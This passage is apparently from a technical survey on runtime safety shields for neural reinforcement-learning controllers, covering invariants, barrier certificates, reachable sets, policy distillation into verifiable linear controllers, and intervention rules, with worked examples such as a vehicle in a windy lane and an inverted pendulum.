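The sets S₀ to S_H show that the controller is safe up to step H. If the system is in Sᵢ, the proof covers only the remaining H − i steps. An inductive invariant shows safety for every future step. It is a single set that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and the system never leaves it under the given controller. In the lane example, [−1, 1] is an inductive invariant if the unsafe states lie outside it, because one step shrinks the interval to [−0.6, 0.6].

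Xiong and Jagannathan use the same observation in their search for safe controllers. If the reachable set at some step lies inside an earlier one, the sets computed so far contain every state the system can reach later. This assumes that the dynamics stay the same and that a controller whose weights change from step to step repeats the weights it used from the earlier step onward.

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) note that invariants are very hard to find for all but the simplest dynamics, so they verify safety only over a fixed horizon, such as the 50 steps a drone might need to fly past some obstacles. Their method trains the network itself to be verifiable, gradually lengthening the horizon and using separate networks for different starting states. It verified safety over horizons up to ten times as long as earlier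 methods could.

Designers can also look for an invariant without computing reachable sets at all. A barrier certificate is a function E that assigns a number to every state s and meets three conditions:

- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the controller can take the system from s to s′ in one step

A run starts with E at or below zero, and E never rises, so the run can't reach an unsafe state. The states with E(s) ≤ 0 form the invariant.

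Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to an inverted pendulum. The state is the angle η from upright and the angular velocity ω. Both start between −20 and 20 degrees (per second, for the velocity), and the pendulum fails if either reaches 90 in either direction. The controller, which they fitted to a neural policy, is

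u = −12.05η − 5.87ω

so it pushes back harder the further the pendulum leans and the faster it falls. For E they allow any polynomial in η and ω of degree at most 4. That leaves 15 unknown coefficients, and a solver finds values that satisfy the three conditions. The result holds for unlimited time, which Zhu and colleagues could not achieve with the neural-network verifiers of the day. The single-pendulum proofs in the 2026 competition, which deal with a network directly, cover one second.

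The invariant is much smaller than the region where the pendulum hasn't failed. The pendulum would presumably fall from some of the missing states. Others may be missing only because no suitable polynomial of degree 4 includes them. Higher degrees allow more shapes but take more computation. If the solver finds no suitable polynomial, the controller may still be safe. Althoff and colleagues note that one barrier function is usually not enough to represent a reachable set accurately.

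The third condition is stricter than an invariant requires, since it would be enough for E to stay at or below zero once it is there. In the lane example, a natural choice is E(x) = x² − 1, which is at most zero exactly on [−1, 1]. At x = 0 the wind can push the vehicle to 0.1, which raises E from −1 to −0.99 and breaks the condition, even though the vehicle is far from the edge. Zhu and colleagues use the stricter version because the average of any two functions that satisfy it also satisfies it, which lets them use efficient solvers.

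### The sets a shield can use

Under a shield, the neural network still chooses most of the actions. It may bring the system to states that the linear controller would never have visited, and the linear controller must be able to take over from any of them. Sets that merely contain the reachable states and exclude the unsafe ones are therefore not enough. If πᵢ is the linear controller at step i, the sets must also satisfy

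f(x, πᵢ(x), w) is in Sᵢ₊₁ for every x in Sᵢ and every allowed disturbance w

In other words, the controller must take the system from any state in set i to a state in set i+1. Wang and Zhu's proof that their shield is safe depends on this property. An inductive invariant also has this property, but the set is the same before and after the step.

Sets have this property automatically if the tool computes each one from the whole of the previous one. Over-approximation preserves the property, because the next set also covers the states reachable from the extra ones. The property can fail if someone computes the sets first and widens them afterwards, for example by drawing a box around each one to make runtime checks faster.

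For example, suppose the weight on the spring fails if its position or velocity goes beyond 1.5 in either direction. The true sets alternate between the upright square and the square standing on its corner, and both stay within the limit. A box around the tilted square has a half-width of 1.41, so it also passes the safety check. But the box has a corner where position and velocity are both 1.41. One step later, one of them is 0 and the other has a magnitude of 2, which counts as failure. The original calculation didn't follow that corner forward because the true sets don't contain it.

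Wang and Zhu draw boxes around their flowpipes to measure how badly a candidate controller violates the safety rule. The extra states that the boxes add are harmless here because they can only make the check stricter. Using the same boxes at runtime to decide whether a state is covered would also require checking that the controller takes every state in each box into the next box.

The tool could instead draw a box around each set and compute the next set from that box. This preserves the property, but the boxes grow through the wrapping effect. In the spring example, the second box has a half-width of 2, so the proof fails even though the system is safe. The remaining option is to keep the original zonotopes or flowpipes, which makes the runtime check slower. To check whether a state is inside a zonotope, the shield has to solve a small optimization problem, while a box needs only a few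 comparisons.

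## Distilling a neural policy into a controller that passes verification

Any simple controller with a safety proof can supply a shield's boundary, but some boundaries are much more useful than others. If a controller keeps a car 50 metres behind the one in front, its verified region may contain no closer states. On almost every trip, the shield would then override a neural policy trained to follow at 20 metres. Designers therefore distil the neural policy into a controller that is simple enough to verify but similar enough to the policy that the verified region covers the states the policy tends to reach.

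The distilled controller can be a rough copy of the neural policy. Zhu and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which a robot with a linear controller could stand up but could not learn to walk efficiently, while a neural policy could do both. They hypothesize that a linear controller can often keep a machine safe even when it can't make the machine perform well.

### Learning from the network's answers

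Zhu and colleagues treat the network as an oracle. They give it states and record its actions, but never look at its weights. The user chooses the form of the simple controller. For the pendulum, with angle η and angular velocity ω, they chose

u = θ₁η + θ₂ω

which leaves two numbers to find. To score a candidate, they run it in simulation and compare its action in each state with the action the network would have taken there. If P is the candidate and π the network, the score for a state s is

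−(P(s) − π(s))² if s is safe
−MAX if s is unsafe

where MAX is a large constant. The best candidate has the highest total. The states come from the candidate's own runs, not the network's. Small errors can take a candidate to states the network would never visit, and a controller fitted only to the network's runs would have learned nothing about what to do there.

The search starts with both weights at zero. In each round it picks a random direction δ and simulates two controllers on opposite sides of the current one, with weights θ + νδ and θ − νδ for some small ν. It then updates the weights:

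θ ← θ + α × (score₊ − score₋)/ν × δ

The weights move towards whichever of the two scored better, and α sets the size of the move. This search produced the earlier pendulum example's controller, −12.05η − 5.87ω.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to train a safe linear controller directly, without the network. In a version of the pendulum task where the action had to stay between −1 and 1, neither reinforcement learning nor random search produced one, despite many attempts at tuning. With the network as a guide, they quickly found one. This is only one system, but a plausible reason for the difference is that the network supplies a target action in every state, while a learner with only a reward has to work out which of its actions earned it.

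The penalty for unsafe states covers only the states that come up in simulation, so a candidate can score well and still fail verification. The penalty can also outweigh the candidate's resemblance to the neural policy, as it did in a test on an oscillator with 18 state variables, where the neural policy often broke the safety limit. About a quarter of the shield's interventions in that test were unnecessary.

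### When the proof fails

A failed proof often doesn't show what to fix. If the controller is actually safe, there is no unsafe run to learn from. Zhu and colleagues instead treat any starting state that no proof covers yet as a counterexample. Their algorithm picks one such state and tries to distil a controller for all the starting states. If verification fails, it considers only a box of starting states around the chosen one and keeps halving the box until a proof succeeds. It then stores the controller with its invariant and looks for a starting state that the stored invariants do not cover.

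They illustrate this with a Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. The position x starts between −2.5 and 2.5 and the velocity y between −2 and 2, and the system fails if either goes beyond 5 in either direction. The first controller was

u = 0.39x − 1.41y

Its invariant left out some starting states, including x = 2.249 and y = 2. Starting from that state, the algorithm found a second controller:

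u = 0.88x − 2.34y

The two invariants together cover every starting state. The final program uses the first controller wherever the first invariant holds, and the second controller in the rest of the second invariant. Neither controller has a proof for all starting states, but the combination does, because each controller keeps the system inside its own invariant.

Of the 15 test systems, 11 needed only one linear controller. The others needed two to four. One of these, a pendulum that had to stay within 23 degrees of upright, needed three. The algorithm may never finish because the boxes can keep shrinking, but it finished on all 15 systems.

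### Keeping every intermediate controller safe

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents REVEL, a method that distils the network repeatedly while it is still learning. REVEL starts with a safe controller that the designers build by hand, then alternates between training the network behind the current shield and distilling the result into a new shield. It checks a range of weights before each change and stays within that range, whereas Zhu and colleagues fit a controller first and verify it afterwards.

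The earlier example of a vehicle in a windy lane, with x′ = x + u + w and w at most 0.1 in either direction, shows how this works. Suppose the vehicle leaves the lane if x goes beyond 1 on either side, and the controller is u = −kx. After one step, the interval [−1, 1] becomes an interval with half-width

|1 − k| + 0.1

This is at most 1 for every k from 0.1 to 1.9, so a verifier can prove that whole range safe at once. If the network behaves like k = 2, a step towards the network might raise k from 1.8 to 1.95. REVEL would then move k back to 1.9, the closest value proven safe.

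With several weights, the range becomes a box, and computing every safe combination in advance is usually intractable. Anderson and colleagues start with a box around the current controller that is larger than one step of the search. They trim it until the verifier can prove that every controller inside is safe. Then they take a step towards the network, move the result back into the box if it falls outside, and compute a new box. The verifier therefore has to check only controllers close to the search path.

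A single linear rule may be a poor match for a network that behaves differently in different parts of the state space. REVEL therefore splits a region in two with a plane, fits a separate safe controller on each side, and keeps the split if the resulting piecewise linear controller imitates the network better. Zhu and colleagues also end up with several linear rules for some systems, but they add a rule only to complete a proof.

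All this checking takes a lot of computing time and manual work. On eight of ten test tasks, shields took up an average of 87% of REVEL's computing time. Anderson and colleagues also had to build a piecewise linear model of each system by hand, for example by replacing sines and cosines with straight-line upper and lower bounds.

### Making the proof part of the objective

Wang and Zhu let the search pass through unsafe controllers, but measure how far each one is from passing verification. Their method, VELM, fits a linear controller that, as noted earlier, has separate weights for each control step:

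πθ(s, t) = K(t)·s + b(t)

Here K(t) contains the weights for step t, b(t) is the constant term, and θ stands for all these numbers. A linear rule can match a curved function well only over a small area, but at any one step the system is likely to be in a fairly small part of the state space. With four state variables, one action and 200 steps, the controller has 1,000 numbers to fit.

The goal is to minimize the average of

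‖πθ(sₜ, t) − πNN(sₜ)‖²

over the states sₜ that the simple controller visits, where πNN is the network. This is the imitation loss. The constraint is that the verifier must prove πθ safe in a model of the system, which Wang and Zhu learn from data.

A verifier that returns only yes or no gives the search no direction, so the search uses a safety loss. For a single rule of the form A·s ≤ b, the loss in a state is the amount by which the state breaks the rule, or zero if it doesn't. If two rules must both hold, the loss is the larger of their two losses. If either rule is enough, it is the smaller. The loss for a reachable set is the largest loss in a box around the set, and the loss for the whole controller is the largest over all steps.

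Suppose the distance between two cars must never fall below zero. If the reachable sets include a distance of −2 metres at step 30 and nothing lower at any other step, the safety loss is 2. A change to the controller that reduces the loss to 0.5 still doesn't prove the controller safe, but the lower loss shows that the change is an improvement, which the search can use. The controller passes verification when the loss is zero.

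The loss can be positive even if the controller is safe. This can happen because of over-approximation or because a safety rule allows alternatives. Suppose a robot avoids an obstacle as long as it stays to the left of the obstacle or above it. If a reachable set contains some states that are only to the left and others that are only above, neither condition holds for the whole set, so the loss is positive although no state touches the obstacle. The search then has to find a controller that, at each step, keeps the whole set to the left or the whole set above.

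To combine the two goals, Wang and Zhu use a Lagrangian, a standard way to turn a constraint into part of the objective:

L(θ, λ) = imitation loss + λ × safety loss

The number λ is the weight on safety. Each round of the search updates both θ and λ:

θ ← θ − η₁ × (gradient of imitation loss + λ × gradient of safety loss)
λ ← λ + η₂ × safety loss

The gradients give the direction in which each loss rises fastest, and η₁ and η₂ set the step sizes. λ keeps rising as long as verification fails.

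In the lane example, suppose again that the network behaves like k = 2. At x = 1, the imitation loss is (k − 2)². After one step from [−1, 1], the safety loss is k − 1.9 for k between 1.9 and 2. When λ is 0, the best k is 2, which has a safety loss of 0.1. The best k falls to 1.95 when λ is 0.1 and to 1.9 when λ is 0.2. At 1.9 the controller passes verification and the safety loss is zero, so raising λ further doesn't move k any farther from the network's value.

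The imitation loss has an ordinary gradient, but the safety loss comes out of a reachability tool that nobody can practically differentiate. Wang and Zhu estimate its gradient by random perturbation, much as Zhu and colleagues do, except that they compare computed reachable sets instead of simulated runs:

gradient ≈ (1/N) × Σ [loss(θ + νωᵢ) − loss(θ − νωᵢ)]/ν × ωᵢ

Each ωᵢ is a random direction, and N is the number of directions. This estimates twice the gradient, but the step size can absorb the factor of two. Each direction requires two reachability computations, so an update with ten directions requires 20.

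Since the safety loss comes from the verifier, the search also moves away from controllers that are safe but hard to verify. This can partly make up for the verifier's approximation errors. The search stops once the safety loss is zero and the imitation loss has settled, though this is not guaranteed to happen.

On average, VELM spent about 28% of its running time building shields. For one obstacle-avoidance task this took 33 seconds in total, compared with nearly eight hours for REVEL on a task of the same name. For cruise control, both took just under a minute. These comparisons are rough because the two papers use different models of each system and may have used different computers.

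### When the policy's goals conflict with safety

Xiong and Jagannathan object that distillation works well only when the network's training objective agrees with safety. They tested this with a pendulum that had to stay within 90 degrees of upright. They trained networks with two rewards, one for safety alone and one that also encouraged the pendulum to keep moving. For each reward, they distilled 50 linear controllers and checked them with the verifier of Zhu and colleagues. Thirty-five of the 50 passed with the safety reward, but none passed with the combined reward.

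The lane example shows how this can happen even if the network itself is safe. Suppose a network earns reward for keeping the vehicle moving, and learns to steer from either side of the lane to a point 0.5 from the middle on the other side. The wind shifts the vehicle by at most 0.1, so it always ends up between 0.4 and 0.6 from the middle, well inside the lane. The linear rule that matches the network at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5 is u = −2x, which gives

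x′ = −x + w

Now the wind can make each swing 0.1 wider than the last, so a vehicle that starts at 0.5 can leave the lane on the sixth step. The rule u = −1.9x is safe, but without wind it makes each swing a tenth smaller than the last, so the vehicle gradually stops moving. The network keeps the vehicle in the lane and moving, but no rule of the form u = −kx can guarantee both.

A controller that changes over time can do better. If the vehicle starts on the right, between 0.4 and 0.6, the rule

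u = −x − 0.5 on the first step, −x + 0.5 on the second, and so on in alternation

matches the network exactly. Each reachable set is only 0.2 wide, and all of them lie inside the lane.

Wang and Zhu tested VELM on two tasks with a similar conflict, both involving a pole on a moving cart. One task rewarded moving the cart far from the centre and the other rewarded tilting the pole, so the best policies operate close to the safety limits. VELM produced verified controllers for both tasks, and the shielded networks earned about as much reward as networks trained without safety constraints. The pendulum result is therefore good evidence against copying such a network with a single linear rule, but not against distillation in general. VELM has both a more flexible controller and an explicit safety constraint, and these tests don't show which of the two explains its better results.

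### Starting from a stable controller

Xiong and Jagannathan themselves don't imitate the network at all. They use linear-quadratic regulators, a standard type of linear controller that minimizes the total cost

J = Σ (sᵀQs + aᵀRa)

where s is the state and a the action. The matrix Q sets the cost of being away from a target state, and R sets the cost of large actions. Such a controller steers the system towards the target, which is normally well inside the safe region.

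Randomly varying Q, R and the model of the system produces a family of ten controllers. A selector then chooses one of the ten for every 100 control steps. Over 1,000 steps there are 10¹⁰ possible sequences, but the search typically checks fewer than 2,000 because it can discard the others. For example, if one sequence's reachable set lies inside another's at the same step, the search drops the sequence with the larger set, because the one with the smaller set is at least as safe.

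This method was much faster than distillation on the linear systems it was designed for. Xiong and Jagannathan compared it with Zhu and colleagues' distillation tool on 20 such systems, and the distillation tool found no verified controller within an hour on 13 of them.

However, the cost J does not account for which states are unsafe. In earlier experiments by Zhu and colleagues, linear-quadratic regulators regularly broke the safety rules. Xiong and Jagannathan deal with this by generating a new family whenever no sequence passes verification.

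Their controllers may also behave quite differently from the network. To compensate, they build the shield first and train the network with it in place, so that the network adapts to it. On most of their test systems, the shielded network performed better than one trained without a shield. Designers who have to shield a finished network can't use this remedy.

*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) also starts with a linear-quadratic regulator, but repairs it if it fails. Its method, Aegis, approximates the system with a linear model, then computes the maximal output admissible set, which contains every starting state from which the controller will never break the safety limits. Any starting state outside this set is a counterexample.

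In Shi and colleagues' pendulum example, the angle starts within 20 degrees and the angular velocity within 20 degrees per second, and both must stay within 30. The initial controller failed for some starting states, including the one where both values are 20. Aegis repaired it by changing each of its two weights by only about 0.011, and the new set covered every starting state. Across eight test systems, an average of 43 out of 1,000 runs became unsafe without the repair step, and none did with it.

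Aegis guides its repairs with the reward rather than the network's actions. Shi and colleagues reason that the network isn't guaranteed to be safe, so imitating it could teach the linear controller unsafe behavior. That concern is fair in states where the network fails, but the network also learned from a reward, and a reward can include goals that conflict with safety. A flaw in either guide wouldn't invalidate the proof, because the controller passes only if the computed set covers all the starting states.

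The method has two main limits: the system must be close enough to linear for the approximation to hold, and the safe region must be convex. In a convex region, a straight line between any two safe states stays inside the region. A region with an obstacle in the middle is not convex, but VELM can handle such regions because its safety rules may include alternatives.

Shi and colleagues also criticize Xiong and Jagannathan's method for occasionally letting unsafe actions through. In Xiong and Jagannathan's own experiments, this happened only when the disturbances were too large for a full proof. With disturbances of up to 0.015 per step, the shielded pendulum had no safety violations during training. At 0.0175, where the method could give only a probabilistic guarantee, there were 13 violations, compared with 1,890 without a shield.

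### How close the copy needs to be

How closely the verified controller needs to resemble the network depends partly on the kind of verified region. In the lane example, [−1, 1] is an invariant for every k from 0.1 to 1.9, so all these controllers allow the network the same actions, however little they resemble it. Reachable sets can be more restrictive. If the vehicle starts between 0.4 and 0.6 and the controller is u = −x, every later set is [−0.1, 0.1]. A network that steered to −0.5 would be outside the verified region after one step, although −0.5 is safe. Resemblance therefore matters more for a method like VELM, whose region consists of reachable sets, than for one that finds a large invariant.

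Anderson and colleagues tested the benefit of resemblance by comparing REVEL with a version that kept its original hand-built shield throughout training. Updating the shield improved performance on four of ten tasks, with large gains on two. In the cruise-control task, the car with the updated shield closed the gap faster and braked later than the car with the fixed shield, still without crashing. On the other six tasks, the original shield was good enough that updating it brought no clear gain.

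Aegis doesn't try to imitate the network, yet its shields intervened about a third less often than those of Zhu and colleagues. This seems to count against imitation, but the two methods also use different rules for deciding when to intervene, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of imitation by itself. Similarity to the network still matters in Aegis, because its shield takes over when the network's action differs from the linear controller's by more than a set threshold.

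Distillation is most useful when a network is already trained and retraining it would be slow. Zhu and colleagues tested this by lengthening the pole in a cart-and-pole task by 15 centimetres after training. The network then failed in 3 of 1,000 runs. Distilling and verifying a new controller took about four minutes, while training a network of that size takes at least 25. The new shield prevented all the failures.

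## The rule that triggers an intervention

Besides a distilled controller and its verified sets, a shield needs a rule for deciding, at every control step, whether to allow the network's action and what to replace it with if not. Most designs check one step ahead and allow the action if the system will still be inside the verified region. The differences between these designs are small, but the safety proofs depend on them.

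### VELM's check

Before the system runs, VELM distils the network into the linear controller πθ and computes the reachable sets S₀ to S_H, where H is the horizon. All of these sets have passed verification. At step t, with the system in state s, the shield of Wang and Zhu works as follows:

1. Take the network's proposed action a.
2. Predict F(s, a), the set of all states that could come next.
3. If F(s, a) fits inside one of the sets S₀ to Sₜ₊₁, carry out a.
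4. Otherwise, find an index i for which s is in Sᵢ, and carry out πθ(s, i), the distilled controller's action for step i.

The prediction is a set because the model is not exact. Wang and Zhu fit a formula f to recorded transitions and add an error range [−ε, ε] wide enough to cover the formula's largest error on those transitions, so F(s, a) is the range f(s, a) ± ε.

The rule accepts an action only if all the predicted states lie in a single set, which is slightly stricter than safety requires. If some were in S₂ and the rest in S₃, the proof would cover all of them, but the rule would still reject the action.

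The replacement action uses the weights for step i, which may not be the current step. Suppose that at step 30 the network has brought the system to a state that belongs only to S₁₂. The verifier has shown that the weights for step 12 are safe in that state, but has not shown that the weights for step 30 are.

### Why the system stays safe

Wang and Zhu prove by induction that at every step t, the state is in some set Sᵢ with i no greater than t. None of these sets contains an unsafe state, so the system never reaches one.

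At every step t, the state is in one of the sets S₀ to Sₜ. This is true at step 0 because the system starts in S₀. If it is true at step t, the state is in Sᵢ for some i ≤ t. The network's action passes the check only if the next state is in one of the sets S₀ to Sₜ₊₁. If the action fails, the distilled controller's action for step i takes the system from Sᵢ into Sᵢ₊₁, and i + 1 ≤ t + 1. The claim is therefore true at step t + 1 in both cases.

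The proof holds for any network, even one that outputs random numbers, but it assumes that the real next state always lies in F(s, a). Wang and Zhu also give a weaker, probabilistic version for a model that is usually but not always right. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey that covers VELM, adds that a shield can fail together with the planner it guards if both rely on the same corrupted camera images.

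### Keeping the index in step with the clock

The proof requires an index i ≤ t, but the algorithm as printed takes the largest i for which s is in Sᵢ, with no upper limit. The sets often overlap, so the largest index can be greater than t.

The earlier example of a vehicle in a windy lane shows the simplest way this can fail. With x′ = x + u + w and the distilled controller u = −0.5x, the reachable sets shrink from [−1, 1] to [−0.6, 0.6], then [−0.4, 0.4] and so on. A vehicle at x = 0.1 is in every set, so the largest index of a set containing it is H. But the distilled controller has weights only for steps 0 to H − 1, so the shield would have no action to apply.

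The shield can also use up the proof too early. Suppose a cart has three steps to move towards a wall at the 10-metre mark, and it can move any distance in a step. The distilled controller moves it 1 metre, then 3, then 3. If the cart starts between 0 and 2 metres, the sets are

S₀ = [0, 2], S₁ = [1, 3], S₂ = [4, 6], S₃ = [7, 9]

The cart is at 1.5 metres, and at every step the network proposes a move that would hit the wall. Since 1.5 is in both S₀ and S₁, the printed rule picks index 1 and immediately moves the cart 3 metres. The cart reaches 4.5 metres after one step and 7.5 after two. With one step still to go, 7.5 is only in S₃, which has no action attached. The shield can reject the network's next proposal but has no action to replace it with. The cart could stand still, but the distilled controller contains no such instruction.

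Choosing the largest i that is no greater than t solves both problems. The cart then makes the moves in order and reaches 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5 metres, where the task ends. The induction guarantees that such an index exists.

The limit of t + 1 in the check on the network's action has the same purpose. From a state in Sᵢ, the proof covers H − i more steps, so at time t it lasts until the end of the task only if i is at most t. The limit also blocks some safe moves. If the network proposes to move the cart from 1.5 to 4.5 metres in the first step, the shield rejects the move because S₂ is not yet available, even though 4.5 metres is safe. The network can fall behind the distilled controller's schedule, but it can get ahead only if the sets overlap.

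### An intervention in the windy lane

Now suppose the lane is wide enough that the vehicle fails only if x is below −2 or above 2, and that u can take any value from −1 to 1. The distilled controller and its sets are unchanged.

At x = 0.8 the network proposes u = +0.3. The wind can shift the result by 0.1 either way, so the next state will be between 1.0 and 1.2. The largest verified set is [−1, 1], and the prediction doesn't fit. The shield intervenes. Since 0.8 is in S₀ and in no later set, it applies the distilled controller's action for step 0:

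u = −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4

The next state is then between 0.3 and 0.5, well inside S₁.

An action passes if it is certain to keep x between −1 and 1, because all the later sets lie inside S₀. At x = 0.8, the network could have proposed any action from −1 to +0.1, not just −0.4.

### The margin before the last chance

This intervention was early. Even at x = 2, the action u = −1 brings the vehicle back to between 0.9 and 1.1. Every state in [−2, 2] can therefore still be saved, and the losing set contains only the states that have already failed. A shield that waited for the last chance would reject +0.3 only if

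x + 0.3 + 0.1 > 2

which means at any x above 1.6. The VELM rule rejects it above 0.6. This gap between leaving the verified region and the last chance is the shield's margin. It can also be measured in time. If the network proposes +0.3 at every step and there happens to be no wind, the vehicle would go from 0.8 to 1.1, 1.4 and 1.7, and only there would a last-chance shield step in, three control steps later.

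So the rule triggers an intervention when the system is predicted to leave the region proved safe, which may happen far from any danger. Zhu and colleagues write that if the predicted state is outside their invariant, they don't know whether entering it would inevitably lead to failure. They only know that the distilled controller is safe if it acts now.

If the model is right, the margin is never negative within the horizon, because the distilled controller can avoid failure from every state in the region until the end of the task. But the proof doesn't cover what happens after that. If a car is 10 metres behind another and closing at 20 metres per second at the last step, it hasn't crashed yet, so the state can belong to the last verified set, and the shield will allow it.

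Margins have several causes. In the lane example, the margin comes only from the choice of S₀. The controller u = −0.5x is also safe from anywhere in [−2, 2], so starting the calculation from that wider interval would have left no margin. In the earlier braking example, the margin comes from the simple controller, which brakes more gently than the car could.

The proof can also miss states that the backup controller would have handled safely. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) measures how many. The researchers trained a small neural network V to mark the states from which a given backup controller stays safe, then used an exact solver to prove that the marked region is invariant. To see how much the region leaves out, they sampled 100,000 states and simulated the backup controller for 100 steps from each. The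 verified region contained about 97% of the states that the backup controller handled safely for a pendulum, 70% for a robot arm and only 45% for a pole on a cart. For the cart, the shield would therefore treat more than half of these states as out of bounds. The comparison doesn't count states that only a better backup controller could save, so it understates how many recoverable states the region leaves out.

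A large safety margin causes no unnecessary interventions if the network never steers the system into it. In Zhu and colleagues' first pendulum example, the shield never interrupted the network in simulation, even though the invariant was small.

### Judging the network by its backup

The rule also has a less obvious bias, because it checks whether the backup controller could take over after the next step, not whether the network's own plan is safe. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) call this problem "safety evaluation on backup" in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. They studied shields that simulate a backup manoeuvre at runtime instead of computing a region in advance, but both kinds have this bias.

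In one simulation, a car is driving on a five-lane road. Its own lane is clear, another vehicle is moving in the next lane, and the backup manoeuvre is to change to an empty lane on the far side. Two of the three shields compared in the simulation changed lanes, although the car could safely have driven straight on. Presumably the other vehicle was about to block the manoeuvre, so the shields carried it out while it was still possible. This makes no sense as driving, but it follows from the rule that a shield must use its backup when the backup is about to become unavailable.

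Kim, Menon and colleagues compare shields by mapping the states in which each one does not override the main controller. For a simulated vehicle passing a round obstacle, they drew the viability kernel, the complement of the losing set, on the same map. The backup manoeuvre led to a line on the opposite side of the obstacle from the main controller's path. Two of the shields intervened in many states where the vehicle could safely have switched later. A distilled controller should cause fewer of these early interventions than an unrelated manoeuvre, since it imitates the network and so tends to go the same way.

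### Early braking in cruise control

Wang and Zhu illustrate their shield with a simulated car that has to follow another closely without hitting it. The lead car changes its acceleration at random. They plot each run as a curve, with distance on one axis and relative speed on the other. The following car first speeds up to close the gap and then slows down to avoid a collision. The distilled controller's reachable sets cover a region of the plot, and the shield keeps the curves inside it.

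Without the shield, the network brakes too late and crashes. With it, the distilled controller takes over in several stretches of the run, some well before the final steps. Wang and Zhu explain that these early interventions keep it possible to avoid a crash later.

Some of the early interventions may not have been physically necessary. The plot doesn't show how many, because it marks the edge of the verified region but not the edge of the losing set.

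### Rules based on an invariant

Zhu and colleagues use a simpler rule. They predict the next state under the network's action. If that state is inside the invariant, the network acts, and otherwise the distilled controller does. The rule needs no index or clock because the invariant is the same at every step, and the guarantee has no time limit. The safety proof has the same two cases as before, but in both the system ends up back in the same set.

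When the proof requires several controllers, as it did for the Duffing oscillator, the network may move the system freely between the controllers' invariants. If the shield intervenes, it uses a controller whose invariant contains the current state.

The printed rule predicts a single next state, which is not enough if there is a disturbance. Suppose the invariant in the windy lane is [−1, 1] and the network proposes +0.15 at x = 0.8. The predicted state of 0.95 passes the check, but a gust can push the vehicle to 1.05. That is outside the invariant, where the distilled program's only instruction is "abort". To be safe, the check has to cover every possible next state, as VELM's does.

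Clement and colleagues use almost the same rule. The shield applies the network's action u if V(f(x, u)) ≤ 0 and otherwise switches to a linear-quadratic regulator. They require only that V stay at or below zero once it is there, which is a looser condition than Zhu and colleagues put on their barrier certificates.

One test of the shield used a one-tenth-scale model racing car with obstacles in its way. In five simulated runs with random obstacles, the main controller crashed every time and the backup controller on its own crashed four times. The shielded car completed all five runs without a collision, and the shield intervened at 58% of the steps on average. Later, a physical car with the same shield drove around six obstacles on a track that was new to it.

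The backup controller crashed in four runs out of five even though it was verified. Its proof covers only states inside the verified region and assumes that the free space on either side of the car never changes. Real obstacles change that space, so the car can end up outside the region even without a control error. Clement and colleagues added emergency braking for such cases. The proof does not cover the braking, so the five clean runs are evidence for the whole system rather than for the rule alone.

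Another design allows the network to leave the invariant. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the network stays in control as long as the shield predicts that a linear backup controller could still return the system to the invariant. This reduces the margin, but the shield must then calculate how far the backup controller can reach while accounting for uncertainty in the dynamics model.

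### Treating the network's choices as noise

Xiong and Jagannathan compare the network's action with what the linear controller would do in the same state. They prove the linear controller safe for disturbances up to some size w′, which can be larger than the real disturbance w. At each step the shield predicts where the network's action could lead, given w, and where the linear controller's action could lead, given w′. The network may act in two cases: if its possible next states all lie inside the linear controller's, or if they lie inside the set of starting states. The shield intervenes only if neither is true. (Strictly, the next states may also be split between the two sets.)

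In the windy lane, suppose the designers have verified u = −0.5x for disturbances of up to 0.25, while the real wind is still at most 0.1. The starting set is [−1, 1] and the vehicle is at x = 0.8. The linear controller would bring it to 0.4, so the verified next states run from 0.15 to 0.65. Three proposals from the network show the possible results:

| Proposed action | Possible next states | Result |
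|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Allowed: inside the verified next states |
| 0 | 0.7 to 0.9 | Allowed: outside them, but inside the starting set |
| +0.3 | 1.0 to 1.2 | The shield applies −0.4 |

The comparison with the linear controller treats the network's deviation as extra wind. The proof covers a disturbance of up to 0.25, and the real wind accounts for up to 0.1. This leaves a margin of 0.15, so the network may differ from the linear controller by up to 0.15 in either direction. If the designers had verified only the real wind, this test would allow only the linear controller's own action, and all of the network's freedom would come from the starting set. That is fine for a vehicle that stays in its lane, but it would leave very little freedom for a drone flying away from its starting point.

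Given the same sets, VELM's rule would usually allow more states, because it accepts any state in any of the earlier sets, not just those close to the linear controller's next state. Xiong and Jagannathan's rule has the advantage of comparing simple boxes, so it never has to check whether a state is inside a complicated reachable set.

The rule also has a problem with timing. The linear controllers follow a schedule, and the proof begins with the starting set at step 0. If the system returns to that set at step 250, the schedule has to restart, but the printed algorithm doesn't specify which step the shield should use. For a system that changes over time, such as the drone in a shifting wind, restarting the schedule isn't enough, because the proof covered the wind from step 0 onwards and the wind from step 250 may be different.

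### Handing control back

None of these rules has a separate procedure for returning control. The shield checks the network's proposal again at every step, and the network is back in charge as soon as a proposal passes. In the windy lane, suppose again that the network proposes +0.3 at every step and that the air happens to be calm. The shield doesn't know that it will stay calm, so its predictions still allow for wind. With VELM's rule, the run begins like this:

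| Step | x | Possible next states under +0.3 | Action carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 | −0.4 (distilled controller) |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.8 | +0.3 (network) |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 to 1.1 | −0.35 (distilled controller) |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.75 | +0.3 (network) |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.85 to 1.05 | −0.325 (distilled controller) |

Control alternates between the network and the distilled controller, and the vehicle swings back and forth. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated platoon of eight cars, the network often proposed another unsafe action at the very next step after the distilled controller had corrected one, so it took several corrections to bring the platoon to a state the network could handle. The shield reduced failures from 40 in 1,000 runs to none, but it intervened 1,080 times. Zhu and colleagues found that every state in which it intervened was unsafe for the network,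 so the repeated interventions here were not a sign of excessive caution.

### Safety without progress

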